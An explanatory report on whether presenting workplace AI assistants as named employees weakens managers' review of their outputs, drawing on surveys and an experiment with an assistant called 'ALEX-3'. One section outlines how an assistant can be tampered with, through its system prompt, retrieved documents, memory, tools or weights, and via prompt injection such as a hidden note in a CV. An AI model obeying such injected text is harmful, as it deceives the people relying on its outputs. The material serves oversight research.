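# Do personified workplace AI assistants make employees less likely to notice tampered outputs?

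## What a personified assistant is, and how its outputs can go wrong

A personified assistant is an AI system that a company presents with human attributes, such as a name, a personality, a job title or a place on the organisational chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical one, Heath Ledger, which handles invoices in the finance department of a mid-sized firm. The firm lists Heath Ledger on the finance team's workflow chart, gives it a job title and description, and holds monthly performance reviews for it. Staff reach it through a shared inbox or a chat thread.

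When an invoice arrives, the software extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date. It matches the invoice to a purchase order, which is the firm's record of what it agreed to buy, and drafts a short memo listing any discrepancies. For routine cases it adds a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. It can request a missing document or schedule an invoice for the next payment run on its own, but the firm makes no payment until a human manager approves it.

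The manager's signature protects the firm only if the manager checks what they are signing. Giving the software a name and a job might make managers check less carefully, which would matter most if someone had secretly changed how the software behaves. Researchers have mostly studied personification and tampering separately, so results about one rarely support firm conclusions about the other.

### The elements of personification

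A firm can personify an assistant through its interface, by giving it a human name, a voice, an avatar or a warm, chatty writing style. It can also give the assistant a job title and a place on the organisational chart, which belong to the firm's own records and cast the manager as a supervisor. AI-employee framing means describing an AI system to staff as a colleague or direct report instead of as a tool. The framing and the interface features can each occur without the other, so a program with no human name or face can still be presented as an employee.

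Wiles and colleagues reserve the term "AI employee" for an agent with a standardised role in the organisation, such as one with access to data, a defined set of tasks or some authority to act. They add that it often uses the same underlying technology as an agent that a person operates directly. So when a firm "hires" Heath Ledger, it can change both how staff see the software and what the software is allowed to do. Renaming the assistant "Invoice Processor" would not change its permission to schedule payments unattended, or the risks that come with that permission.

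Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish anthropomorphic design, the humanlike cues a designer adds, from anthropomorphism, a user's attribution of human qualities to the machine. Giving an assistant a persona may not lead staff to attribute human qualities to it, and people sometimes do so when an assistant has no persona.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested some of the elements of personification separately. They had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. Each person met one of eight versions, which combined a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or the label "bot#156", and a humanlike or machine-like way of communicating. On a seven-point scale of how human the adviser seemed, humanlike communication added 0.29 points, the photo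 added 0.20 (a borderline result), and the name added 0.007, which is effectively zero. None of the three had a statistically significant direct effect on trust, alone or in combination. People who found the adviser more human did trust it more, but the researchers could not randomly assign that perception, so the link could run in either direction. The study used questionnaires and did not measure whether anyone checked the advice.

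A chatbot's name may still affect how human it seems. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment by Araujo, who compared a chatbot called "Jamie" that used informal language with one that had a machine-style name and formal language. People saw the Jamie version as more human, but because the name and language changed together, their effects can't be separated. The effect of one cue can also depend on which others are present. The same review describes tests in which nonverbal cues, a category that includes typing indicators and emoticons, made a chatbot seem less human on their own but more human alongside identity or verbal cues.

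Other experimenters group humanlike features differently. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) puts response speed, text length and emojis in one group, and warmth and emotional language in another. Wiles and colleagues gave an assistant called ALEX-3 a name, a place on the organization chart and six months' service all at once. A finding about chatty language is therefore poor evidence about the effect of putting an assistant on the chart. Heath Ledger has a name, a title and a chart entry but, as far as its inventors' description shows, no face and no small talk. Even combined, these results don't predict how its manager will behave.

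### Trust, reliance and verification

Suppose Heath Ledger recommends that a manager pay £4,800 to a stationery supplier. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), following earlier work by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the manager's act of accepting the recommendation and signing.

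Verification is a separate act, in which the employee checks the output against something other than the assistant that produced it. Opening the purchase order counts, and so does calling the supplier on a number the firm already has. Asking Heath Ledger whether it is sure does not count, because the answer comes from the same assistant that produced the memo. Checking the supporting links in the approval packet counts only partly, because a linked purchase order may be independent evidence, but the software chose which one to link.

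Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour, mainly accepting an output that is wrong. They point out that trust and reliance do not always change together, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A manager who distrusts Heath Ledger may still sign sixty packets unchecked before lunch on the last day of the month, while one who trusts it may open every purchase order because the auditors will ask. A questionnaire showing that people trust a humanlike assistant more is therefore only weak evidence that they check its outputs less.

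Counting wrong decisions can also miss overreliance. A manager who signs a packet unread does no damage if the packet happens to be right. The manager could do this a hundred times without an error, but would have signed a bad invoice just as readily. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat low verification combined with high reliance as a possible sign of overreliance, even when the usual measures look fine. The remedies they propose include controlled studies with planted errors.

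Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total, describe two kinds of mistake it causes. In an error of commission, the manager acts on a wrong recommendation without consulting other information, for example by paying an invoice the firm does not owe. In an error of omission, the manager fails to act because no warning appeared, for example when the memo does not mention a duplicate invoice and the firm pays twice. Citing an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, they report that undue trust becomes more likely as verification gets harder. Greater accuracy can also worsen the bias, because users stop checking a system they have found reliable.

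Automation bias doesn't require a persona. A nameless invoice program that is right nearly all the time and tedious to check should already produce it. Any effect of giving the program a name would add to that bias, so an experiment can only detect it by comparing the named assistant with an otherwise identical nameless one.

### Where someone can alter an assistant

Tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to an assistant's instructions, data, memory, tools or weights that alters its outputs. How far the effect spreads depends on which of these is changed. A compromised agent is an assistant that behaves differently because of tampering but still appears to work normally.

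| Part of the assistant | What it holds, for an invoice assistant | How far a change can reach |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the assistant receives before any user's message, such as which discrepancies to report | Every invoice and every user, until someone restores the text |
| Retrieved documents | Invoices, emails and purchase orders that the assistant reads | Usually the tasks that draw on the altered document |
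| Memory | Notes from earlier work, such as a supplier's usual terms | Later tasks that use the note |
| Tools | Programs that the assistant calls, such as the purchase-order search | Every task that calls the altered tool |
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn inputs into outputs | Potentially everything, with no readable text to inspect |

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the assistant reads, which the assistant then follows as if its user had given it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note concealed in a job applicant's CV that biases an HR assistant's hiring advice. An attacker doesn't need access to the company's systems to do this, only a way to get the assistant to read a document. An invoice assistant is exposed to this risk because it routinely reads documents from outsiders.

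Changing the system prompt normally requires some form of access, but a single edit affects everyone, which is why the editable instructions of Lilli, the in-house assistant at the consultancy McKinsey, matter here. The system prompt also often contains the persona. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* made its chatbot more or less humanlike by varying the system prompt. Someone who edits the prompt could change one rule about discrepancies and leave the name and friendly tone alone, so Heath Ledger would seem the same to the manager as the day before.

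### Ordinary errors and tampered outputs

Suppose the stationery invoice is for £4,800 and the software misreads it as £8,400. The purchase order has £4,800, so the matching step finds a difference and the memo lists a price mismatch. Even if that step fails, a careful reader can find the mistake because the line items on the invoice will not add up to the total in the memo.

Now suppose someone has altered the assistant to let this supplier's inflated invoices through. The supplier bills £8,400, and the memo gives that amount, cites a purchase order and lists no discrepancies. The memo's figures all agree with each other, so the manager would have to open the purchase order to see evidence of the inflation. The same thing happens the following month, and by then £8,400 looks like the normal price.

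Auditors have long drawn a similar distinction. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), from the board that sets international auditing standards, separates fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional. It puts the risk of missing a material misstatement higher for fraud than for error, and warns that procedures that are effective at finding error may not find fraud. Fraud by management is harder to find than fraud by employees, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls. A person who can rewrite an assistant's standing instructions has a comparable advantage. This is an analogy from accounting, and the standard has no data on how people review AI outputs, but the reasoning carries over because someone who deliberately falsifies an output can anticipate how it will be checked.

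Accidental errors and tampering are harder to tell apart in practice. Software can misread the same supplier's layout every month without anyone intending it, and a language model can invent a detail and then write a consistent memo around it. Some tampering is also clumsy. Repetition gives the firm another chance to catch the problem, since someone who compares a year of payments across suppliers may notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single memo.

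The manager's frame of mind also matters. Li and colleagues, who study tampering, not personification, argue that a person who has delegated a task stops asking "Is this safe?" and starts asking "Is this done?" A manager who would be suspicious of an unexpected email from a stranger is inclined to sign a finished packet from an assistant whose job is to produce such packets.

This limits what proofreading experiments can show about tampering. Wiles and colleagues planted errors in documents and changed only the description of who had drafted them, so they tested how personification affects the detection of ordinary errors. Their experiment did not include a tampered assistant, and a manager who is good at spotting a wrong total might still miss a tampered memo whose totals all agree.

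### Scoring a reviewer

Take a document with 10 errors. A reviewer makes 6 flags, and 4 of them mark real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags: 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 4 out of 6, or 0.67. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 ÷ (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50

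Wiles and colleagues use F1 as their main measure of review quality, scoring each manager across all the documents they reviewed.

F1 does not depend on how many correct items the reviewer rightly left alone. The reviewer above made 2 false flags. If the document had 90 correct items, the false-alarm rate (the share of correct items wrongly flagged) is 2 in 90, or about 2 per cent. If it had 10, the rate is 20 per cent. Recall, precision and F1 are identical in both cases, but the reviewer in the first case is far better at telling correct items from errors.

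Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, makes this exact. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell a real problem from a harmless item, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before raising a flag. With H for recall (the "hit rate"), F for the false-alarm rate, and Z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, the formulas are:

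Sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The reviewer with 90 correct items has a sensitivity of about 1.76, and the one with 10 has about 0.59.

The distinction matters for personification because a named assistant could lower recall in two ways. A manager might read less attentively and become less able to tell good lines from bad. Or the manager might notice just as much but hesitate to mark down a "colleague", in which case false alarms should fall too. A firm would want a different remedy for each problem, but it can't tell from recall alone which one it has.

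Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this sort in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some alone and some with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who received a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those working alone. Participants who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not change the threshold. The study did not involve personas or tampering, and its word task was very different from accounts payable work, but Heath Ledger's approve, reject or hold is the same general kind of recommendation.

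False alarms also determine whether people can tolerate a check in daily work. Suppose one invoice in a thousand has been tampered with, and a manager catches every one of these but also wrongly queries 5 per cent of the rest. The manager will raise about 50 false queries for each correct one, so the precision, or share of queries that are correct, will be about 2 per cent.

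## How many workplaces name their assistants, and how much workers check

Before running their experiment, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23 per cent said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or work charts, and 31 per cent said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. The survey measured how common presenting AI as an employee is, and did not cover tampering.

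The researchers recruited people through an expert network, a company that supplies professionals for research. They accepted only private-sector staff who managed others or reviewed their work. About 85 per cent were in the United States. The rest were in Canada and the European Union, according to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for a research initiative at MIT. The 23 per cent is also a share of managers rather than firms, so big companies count for more because they employ more managers.

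Respondents answered yes or no to the statement "My company has AI agents listed on our org and/or work charts." A note defined "agents" as software that takes on tasks or roles. A work chart shows how people and AI systems divide work, so a yes could mean anything from a named direct report to a box in a process diagram.

Some firms treat AI agents much like employees. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers about an agent that has a job description and performance targets and counts as a peer on the team. The researchers call it Orion to protect the firm's identity. Krass describes a firm where staff respond to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. The bank BNY Mellon has reported having "digital employees" on its payments team, a role close to Heath Ledger's.

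The 23 per cent of managers whose firms put AI agents on the organisation chart overlap only partly with the 31 per cent whose firms framed AI as a teammate. Where agents were on the chart, 51 per cent of managers reported the teammate framing, compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. So roughly 12 per cent of all the managers reported both practices, and nearly as many reported agents on the chart but no teammate framing. At the firms with agents on the chart, 76 per cent of managers also said their organisation framed AI as a tool, so at least a quarter of them must have reported both framings.

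The 23 per cent estimate may be too high for workplaces in general. Wiles and colleagues cite two 2025 surveys that put the share of organisations using agentic AI (AI that can take actions as well as return text) at 23 and 35 per cent. If those figures are right, the estimate would require between two thirds and all of the firms with agents to put them on their organisation charts. More likely, the sample leaned towards early adopters, or some managers read "AI agent" loosely. Estimates of agent use vary widely with the definition. Smith (2026), in *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame*, cites research by KPMG Canada in which 77 per cent of Canadian organisations already used agents for tasks such as sharing knowledge.

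Employees seem less keen than employers to see AI as a colleague. In Slingshot's *41% of employers see AI as another member of the team* (2026), a report from a seller of work-management software, 41 per cent of employers were ready to embrace AI as a team member. Among employees, 52 per cent saw AI more as a helpful tool and 20 per cent saw it as a coworker. Even among workers aged 18 to 28, the most receptive group, only 28 per cent chose "coworker". Wiles and colleagues surveyed managers at firms without agents on the org chart, who had just reviewed documents attributed to an AI tool. More than half said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only a third were comfortable with putting one on the chart.

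If most staff still think of the assistant as a tool, a name and a title may change their behaviour very little. The label would matter in firms where people have come to take it seriously.

### The firms that put agents on the chart

Wiles and colleagues compared managers who answered yes to the chart question with those who answered no.

| Share of managers | Agents on the chart | No agents on the chart |
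|---|---|---|
| Work at a firm with more than 10,000 employees | 31% | 17% |
| Work at a firm with 100 employees or fewer | 15% | 25% |
| Work in technology | 22% | 17% |
| Work in financial services | 19% | 16% |
| Hold a post below director level | 43% | 30% |
| Have a direct manager who encourages AI use | 71% | 53% |
| Say the organisation dissuades AI use | 18% | 9% |
| Use generative AI at least weekly | 85% | 77% |
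| Say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly | 66% | 59% |

The practice is most common in large firms and somewhat more common in technology and finance. Managers there use AI more and get more encouragement to do so, but they are also twice as likely to say that their organisation discourages AI use. Large companies may well send contradictory messages, with one department promoting a product that another restricts. But some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and if any respondents did so here, they would have raised several figures in the first column together, including the figure for thorough review.

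The last row is the only one about checking, and it is weak evidence against the worry that personification makes people careless. The statement, "I review AI-generated content more thoroughly", didn't specify a comparison, so a manager could have meant more thoroughly than last year, than colleagues do, or than they review a person's work. The gap is also small for the size of the sample. With about 290 managers in the first group and at most 971 in the second, the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from about 1 point to 13. In the later experiment, the AI-employee label reduced the number of errors that managers at these same firms caught.

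Managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate were more optimistic and more eager to adopt it, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use it. Managers whose leaders presented AI as a tool were also eager to adopt it, without the same rise in insecurity. One manager quoted by Krass said that putting AI on the org chart was the way to make people feel easily replaceable. Someone who feels that way about an assistant like Heath Ledger might look for its mistakes, which would counteract any tendency to approve its memos unchecked. These findings are correlations, and the survey did not observe whether anyone checked AI output.

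### What workers say about checking

The surveys on how much workers check AI outputs cover workplace AI in general. They did not compare personified assistants with plain ones or involve tampering. They can give a rough idea of how much workers check before any effect of giving the assistant a name or job title.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG ran one of the best-known studies of AI use at work. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that most employees in the study used AI regularly but admitted that they did not fact-check its results before using them at work. Nearly half of those who used AI on the job also said they did not trust it, so distrust evidently doesn't guarantee checking. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* suggests that pressure to use AI may be part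 of the problem. Half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI, while only half of those in advanced economies said their employer offered training in responsible AI or had policies on its use.

A newer survey produced a lower figure. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, questioned more than 1,000 employed US adults. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35 per cent said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it, and 15 per cent had used AI tools without telling their manager. The two results are compatible because workers can review output without fact-checking it. A manager who rereads Heath Ledger's memo for typing errors has reviewed it, but fact-checking it would mean opening the purchase order.

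A TechRadar headline from October 2026 made the much starker claim that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them (Cawley, 2026, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*). Resume Now's figures don't support so sweeping a claim, since close to two thirds of workers fall outside the 35 per cent who seldom review AI output. But if "verifying" means consulting a separate source, the headline could be closer to the truth than that figure suggests.

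Seniority also seems to matter. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, asked 5,002 US office workers whether they trusted AI more than their own judgment. All of them used AI and worked for employers with at least 100 staff. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 per cent of executives and 34.8 per cent of managers said yes, compared with 16.3 per cent of individual contributors, who manage nobody. The survey included only 503 executives, so the small difference between them and the managers means little, but the gap between both groups and individual contributors is large. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks AI suits executives because they need quick answers and it summarises well, whereas individual contributors more often face a specific problem that a summary doesn't solve.

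This is a concern for a firm that relies on a manager's signature, because the people who approve payments come from the ranks most inclined to defer to the software. A clerk who handles the stationery account every week may be better placed to notice a strange price. However, Peck notes that the survey measured trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice in important decisions.

Workers sound far more careful when asked about principles. Human Resources Director's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports a Connext Global survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI in their daily work. Only 17 per cent said AI could run on its own with minimal human involvement, while 35 per cent thought reliable AI needed light review and another 35 per cent thought it needed dedicated oversight. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), half of the AI users surveyed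 named quality control of AI output as a human skill that becomes more important as AI takes on more work, more than named any other skill.

People can easily believe that AI needs oversight and still assume that someone else is providing it. The manager who signs Heath Ledger's packets may think the clerk has compared the prices, while the clerk expects the manager to compare them before signing. Both could truthfully tell Connext that AI needs oversight.

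Most of these sponsors sell software or other products related to AI at work, and some of them benefit from publicity about careless or overconfident staff. A survey by WalkMe, a software vendor, found that employees had largely stopped faking expertise in AI. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that this reflected unearned confidence rather than progress (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*). He may be right, but the survey can't confirm it, because people's answers about their own expertise don't measure how well they use AI.

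### What tech workers make of humanlike AI

Focus groups can show more than percentages about how people think about a humanlike assistant. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held remote focus groups with 30 US technology workers in October and November 2023.

The researchers, who work at Google, ran one session for each of six kinds of job (such as engineering, product management and communications) and a seventh with a mix of jobs. They opened each session with examples of technologies that people sometimes call humanlike, but did not define the term. The participants then said how far they agreed with deliberately blunt statements about humanlike AI in their work.

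The people in the technology industry whom Díaz and colleagues studied did not agree on what "humanlike" meant, and they linked different humanlike features to a broad range of hazards for individuals, for their professions and for society. Díaz and colleagues describe them as working in an "unsettled knowledge environment", where people rely on what they know from their own role when guidance is missing. If people in the technology industry lack a shared idea of how a humanlike assistant might affect its users, a finance department that has just been given an assistant with a human name probably lacks one too.

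The study can't show how common these views are, because it included only thirty people, the opening examples may have shaped what they said, and the discussion was mostly about chatbots. The sessions also took place before surveys covered agents on organisational charts. The workers described hazards they anticipated, and the researchers did not test whether any of these hazards made people check less.

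Díaz and colleagues also cite earlier psychological research suggesting that people can automatically treat a machine as humanlike, even when explicitly told that it isn't. They conclude that digital literacy alone does not prevent this. Reminding staff that a named assistant is only software may therefore protect a firm less than it expects.

### When knowing that AI was involved lowers trust

An "AI" label can also make people more suspicious. In experiments that Meyers and colleagues published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, supervisors trusted employees' reports less when AI had been used. The supervisors were judging a human employee's work, so the experiments concern disclosure of AI use, not personification or tampering.

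Workers report a similar preference for people. In another Resume Now survey, from August 2026, 72 per cent said they would follow a coworker's judgment over AI output if the two conflicted. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* reports that 97 per cent turned first to their own judgment, coworkers or managers for decisions at work, and that 91 per cent expected some disclosure of AI use in work content.

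These answers seem to conflict with Charter's finding that a third of managers trust AI over themselves, but the questions differ. Someone can trust the software's judgment more than their own and still prefer a colleague's to either. Charter also surveyed only people who use AI at work, and it separated managers from other staff.

Resume Now's question contrasted a coworker with AI, but AI-employee framing presents a personified assistant as both. If the word "AI" puts a manager on guard and "employee" reassures them, the two effects could cancel out, and the result might depend on which word the manager takes more seriously. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily mean better checking. A supervisor who thinks less of a report because AI helped write it may mark it down without finding any errors.

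### The limits of self-reports

In a survey, two managers may both say they always review the assistant's work, even though one opens the purchase order and the other only rereads the memo. People also like to appear diligent, so they probably check less than they claim.

Tampering makes self-reports even less useful, because workers can't report altered outputs they missed. If nobody in a survey recalls a tampered memo, there may have been none, or everyone may have signed them without noticing. Researchers can only tell the difference by planting the altered outputs themselves, as in the later study of people working with compromised agents.

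Workers' confidence is no better a guide, because people can easily be sure of a judgment they have no real ability to make. Resume Now showed 1,006 US workers two workplace messages and asked which one AI had written. According to WICPA's *Workplace survey* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's institute of accountants, 48 per cent chose the wrong one, and 74 per cent of those were confident in their answer. Guessing would have produced about 50 per cent, so as a group the workers did no better than chance. However, the survey tested only one pair of messages, and recognising AI's writing is a different skill from spotting a false figure in it.

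Comparing firms brings a further difficulty, because those that put agents on the chart differ in so many other ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of managers at large firms and 50 per cent at small ones review AI output thoroughly, and that putting an agent on the chart lowers both figures by 5 points. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the managers with agents on the chart work at large firms, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The overall rates are then:

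With agents on the chart: 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 45 = 66 per cent

Without: 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59 per cent

These are the same percentages Wiles and colleagues found, even though the chart entry in this example makes every kind of firm worse at reviewing. The real difference in firm size was smaller than the invented one, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the firms also differed in industry, how often managers used AI and how strongly their bosses encouraged it, any of which could affect how carefully people check. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers have to give managers identical documents and randomly choose what to tell them about the author.

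## Managers reviewing documents from "ALEX-3"

Wiles and colleagues ran that kind of experiment in January 2026, with managers from their own survey. It tested how AI-employee framing affects people's ability to catch ordinary errors, and involved no tampering. On average, the framing made almost no difference. Managers who were told that an AI tool had drafted the documents averaged an F1 score of 0.481. Telling managers that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee, lowered the average by 0.003. The standard error was 0.019, so the true average effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03.

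Managers whose firms already had AI agents on the organisational chart did catch fewer errors when they thought ALEX-3 was the author. The headlines about AI employees making people careless are based on this smaller group.

### The design

Managers first filled in the survey, which asked about AI agents on the chart and ended with a short document to check for errors. The researchers used the scores on this document to adjust for differences in reviewing skill. Managers answered the chart question before they had heard of ALEX-3, so the experiment can't have influenced their answers.

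Of the 1,261 people surveyed, 857 returned for the second session. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which told them to pick the number 3 in a block of questions. Of the remaining 813 managers, 261 read about an AI tool, 274 about ALEX-3 and 278 about a human employee called Alex.

Finance managers reviewed budget documents, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Each manager had five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to get through as many as possible, using an interface for highlighting, flagging and commenting. Everyone in the same field saw the same five documents, in varying order. Only the opening description differed, but it differed in several ways at once. The version for finance managers gave these details:

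| Detail in the description | AI tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using the tool | ALEX-3 | Alex |
| Time in use or on the team | Recently started | Six months | Six months |
| Direct report of the manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| On the department's chart | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Background | Generative AI that works from earlier reports and company guidelines | Generative AI that works from earlier reports and guidelines | Recent hire from a similar role elsewhere |

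Afterwards the researchers asked the managers who had drafted the documents. About 76 per cent of the AI-tool group answered correctly, compared with about 89 per cent of the ALEX-3 group and 74 per cent of the Alex group. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, including those who answered incorrectly. Managers who never noticed who had drafted the documents can't have reacted to it, so including them would make any real effect look smaller.

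These figures come from a draft dated 13 March 2026. MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026) gave the same headline numbers in April. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight" instead of "Evidence on Oversight and Accountability". It still reports a 16 per cent fall in error detection.

### Results for all the managers

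Most managers missed most of the errors, regardless of who they were told had written the documents. In the AI-tool group, managers missed an average of about 59% of errors (recall of 0.41). The ALEX-3 description lowered recall by only 0.003, so any effect of the label on managers in general is small compared with the number of errors they miss anyway.

The other main outcomes also differed little between the groups. When asking for a second reviewer carried a possible penalty, the rate of asking was 46 per cent in the AI-tool group and 2 percentage points higher in the ALEX-3 group, with a standard error of 4 points. Managers in the ALEX-3 group also assigned themselves about 1.5 points less of the responsibility for the documents. Both differences are well within chance.

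The description made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, though it did not change the average quality of their reviews. About 58 per cent of the AI-tool group said they would be comfortable doing so, and reading a few sentences about ALEX-3 as a direct report raised that by 11 points.

### Firms with agents already on the chart

Wiles and colleagues expected the framing to matter mainly where an employer had made it credible. A manager whose firm has no AI employees may treat ALEX-3 as a fiction invented for a study, whereas a manager who already works with an AI agent that has a job description has an established way of dealing with one.

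Their statistical model has one term for the effect of the ALEX-3 description at firms without agents on the chart, which was 0.015 on F1. A further term gives the extra effect at firms with agents on the chart, which was −0.084. The effect at firms with agents on the chart is the sum of the two:

0.015 + (−0.084) = −0.069

Managers at these firms who read about an AI tool scored 0.44 on average. A fall of 0.069 from that average is about 16 per cent, which is the figure in the draft.

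This fits with the null result for all managers combined. If 23 per cent of the managers were at firms with agents on the chart, as in the original survey, the average effect should be about 0.77 × 0.015 + 0.23 × (−0.069), or −0.004. The small rise among the other managers cannot be distinguished from zero, so it does not show that the framing helps anyone.

At firms with agents on the chart, managers caught 37% of the errors in the AI-tool group and about 30% with ALEX-3 as the author, a drop in recall of about 0.07.

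Precision also fell, from 0.70 to about 0.62. At these rates, managers in the AI-tool group would raise about 16 false flags while catching 37 real errors, and those in the ALEX-3 group would raise about 18 while catching 30. Reluctance to criticise a "colleague" would have reduced false flags, so the pattern looks more like less attentive reading, although the estimate for precision is less certain than the one for recall.

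### Why some accounts give 18 per cent

Three of the researchers work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and the firm's own summaries give a different number. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* and *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) both report that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee.

The 18 per cent figure most likely refers to recall and the 16 per cent figure to F1. "Fewer errors caught" describes recall, and the recall results are consistent with 18 per cent. In the AI-tool group, recall was 0.423 at firms without agents on the chart, and the model's estimate for firms with agents on the chart is 0.030 lower, at 0.393. The fall of 0.071 is 18 per cent of 0.393. Dividing by the group's actual average of 0.37 would give 19 per cent.

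Both BCG summaries mention a study of more than 1,200 managers but omit that the drop occurred only at firms with agents on the chart. This omission matters much more than the difference between 16 and 18 per cent. A reader would naturally conclude that the average manager catches 18 per cent fewer errors, when the average effect was close to zero. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also omits the condition.

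In the article, Rogelberg also writes that participants in the AI-employee group were more worried about being replaced. In the March draft, however, the experiment had no detectable effect on job insecurity. The finding about worry comes from correlations in the earlier survey.

The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, keeps the condition and says that the stated author generally made little difference. HCAMag and Krass also keep it, but both say that managers were most careful with the human employee's work. The experiment doesn't support that for managers as a whole, because average F1 scores for Alex's documents and the AI tool's were within 0.001 of each other. Krass also describes the 16 per cent as a fall in "monitoring intensity", but F1 measures how accurately managers flagged errors, and a manager who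 reads slowly can still miss many of them.

### Asking for a second reviewer

After the timed review, managers could ask for someone else to check the documents. When asking carried no penalty, 98 per cent of the AI-tool group at firms without agents on the chart did so. The researchers expected this and asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested another review would gain three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lose three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had.

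At firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, half the AI-tool group took the gamble. The ALEX-3 description raised that share by 22 percentage points, a 44 per cent increase and statistically the strongest of the main results. Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Rogelberg that taking the gamble looks like "passing the buck" because it makes more work for somebody else.

But passing the work on was often the right choice. Under the ticket rule, managers should ask for help when they think they have probably missed more than half the errors, and most people in this group had missed that many. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often each manager's choice matched their actual performance. Among managers at firms with agents on the chart, the modelled match rate was about 51 per cent with the AI tool and 68 per cent with ALEX-3, so the ALEX-3 group made better decisions about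 when to get help even though they reviewed worse.

Part of that improvement comes simply from more managers asking for help. Suppose that 70 per cent of managers catch fewer than half the errors, and that all managers decide at random whether to ask for help. If half of them ask, 50 per cent of the decisions will be right. If 72 per cent ask, 59 per cent will be right, even though nobody has become a better judge of their own work. The remaining gain, from 59 to 68 per cent, could mean that some managers knew they had done a poor job, but with so few people it could also be chance.

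The extra requests could even make up for the weaker first review. Suppose a second reviewer catches 40 per cent of whatever the manager missed, close to the average recall in the experiment. Suppose also that managers who ask for help have missed as many errors as those who don't. Out of 100 errors, the two reviews together would then catch:

AI tool: 37 + 0.50 × 63 × 0.40 = about 50

ALEX-3: 30 + 0.72 × 70 × 0.40 = about 50

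The firm would get the same quality and pay for 22 more second reviews per 100 managers. The experiment had no actual second reviewer, so whether one would reach 40 per cent is unknown. In a real finance department, a colleague who receives a packet that Heath Ledger prepared and a manager has already read may assume there is little left to find. Managers may also be more reluctant to request a second review when it takes up a busy colleague's afternoon than when they give up three tickets.

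### Who managers held responsible

The researchers' main explanation is that describing the AI as an employee makes managers feel less responsible for errors. They asked managers to divide 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. At firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers in the AI-tool group gave themselves 51 points and the AI system 19. Managers in the ALEX-3 group gave themselves about 9 points fewer and the AI system about 8 more, with a smaller increase for their team.

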